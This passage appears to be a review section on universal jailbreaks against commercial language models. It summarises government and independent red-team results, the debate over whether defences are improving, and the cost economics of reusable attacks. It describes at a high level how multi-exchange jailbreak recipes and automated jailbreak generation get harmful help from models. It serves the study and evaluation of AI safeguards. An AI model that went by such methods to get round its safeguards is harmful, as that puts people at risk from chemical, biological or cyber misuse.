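Rando and colleagues note that companies update commercial language models without announcing it and add filters that outsiders can't inspect. Two teams that test a model under the same name may therefore be testing different systems, and neither can tell whether the model itself or a filter stopped an attack.

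### Universal jailbreaks in current models

Government testers and independent researchers now look for universal jailbreaks in commercial systems before or after release. They use the term a little more loosely than researchers who optimise suffixes, because the jailbreak need not be one fixed string. Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks*, about tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that consistently gets accurate, harmful information from a model through a task requiring many exchanges.

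The UK's AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of tests and describes safeguards as improving but still varying between companies. According to Computer Weekly, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations.

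In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This weakens the case for measuring robustness by the hours experts need to find a jailbreak, because a method that takes people a long time to develop may then run with little human effort.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) reports how well four leading models resisted attempts to make them reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI's testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but every attack they ran on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. They found no universal jailbreak for either of those two models below an estimated cost of $14,000. The cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold across the four.

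AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* nevertheless describes a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result, which covers only the attacks and budget its testers used. Newer models have also replaced most of the four since July.

None of these tests isolates the effect of adversarial training. Companies combine it with other safety training, filters on prompts and answers, and monitoring of accounts, so testers can seldom tell which layer stopped an attack. Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate investment in safeguards. Across the models he compared, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will resist them better.

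### The dispute over progress

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks and defences for language models is making no measurable progress, because nobody has a precise definition of harm, a meaningful limit on attacks or a reliable way to find the strongest one. A lower attack success rate in a new paper may therefore come from a better defence, a weaker attack or a more lenient judge. They accept that newer models are harder to attack on average, but argue that resistance to the strongest attacks has barely improved, since attackers can still get harmful answers from most models.

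Defenders can reply that security rarely means stopping every attacker. A safeguard that makes an attack take hours instead of minutes, or cost a hundred times as much, will stop many people who would have tried an easier one. On this view, the test results from the AI Security Institute and FAR.AI are evidence of progress, even though some attack still works.

Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a defence isn't secure if someone can break it by running ordinary graphics processors for a day. They contrast such defences with cryptography, where breaking a code would take more computation than anyone has. But they grant that an imperfect filter has practical value if it stops unsophisticated attackers.

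Much of this disagreement is about which attacker to plan for. Making attacks slower and more expensive does a lot to stop someone with little money or patience, but very little to stop a well-funded group seeking help with a biological weapon. Rando and colleagues add that layers of secret safeguards may protect users today while preventing outsiders from finding out how secure the system is.

Universal attacks weaken the argument from cost because attackers can reuse them. A jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find costs $14 per request if it works on a thousand requests. If each harmful answer is worth $20 to the attackers, they recover the cost of the search after 700 answers. To make the attack unprofitable, the developer has to detect and block the jailbreak before then.

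A company that runs its own model can respond to a new attack by adding a filter or by training the model on the attack, as OpenAI does for its browser agent. A developer that has released the weights can't change the copies people have already downloaded, so a universal jailbreak keeps working on those copies for as long as anyone uses them.
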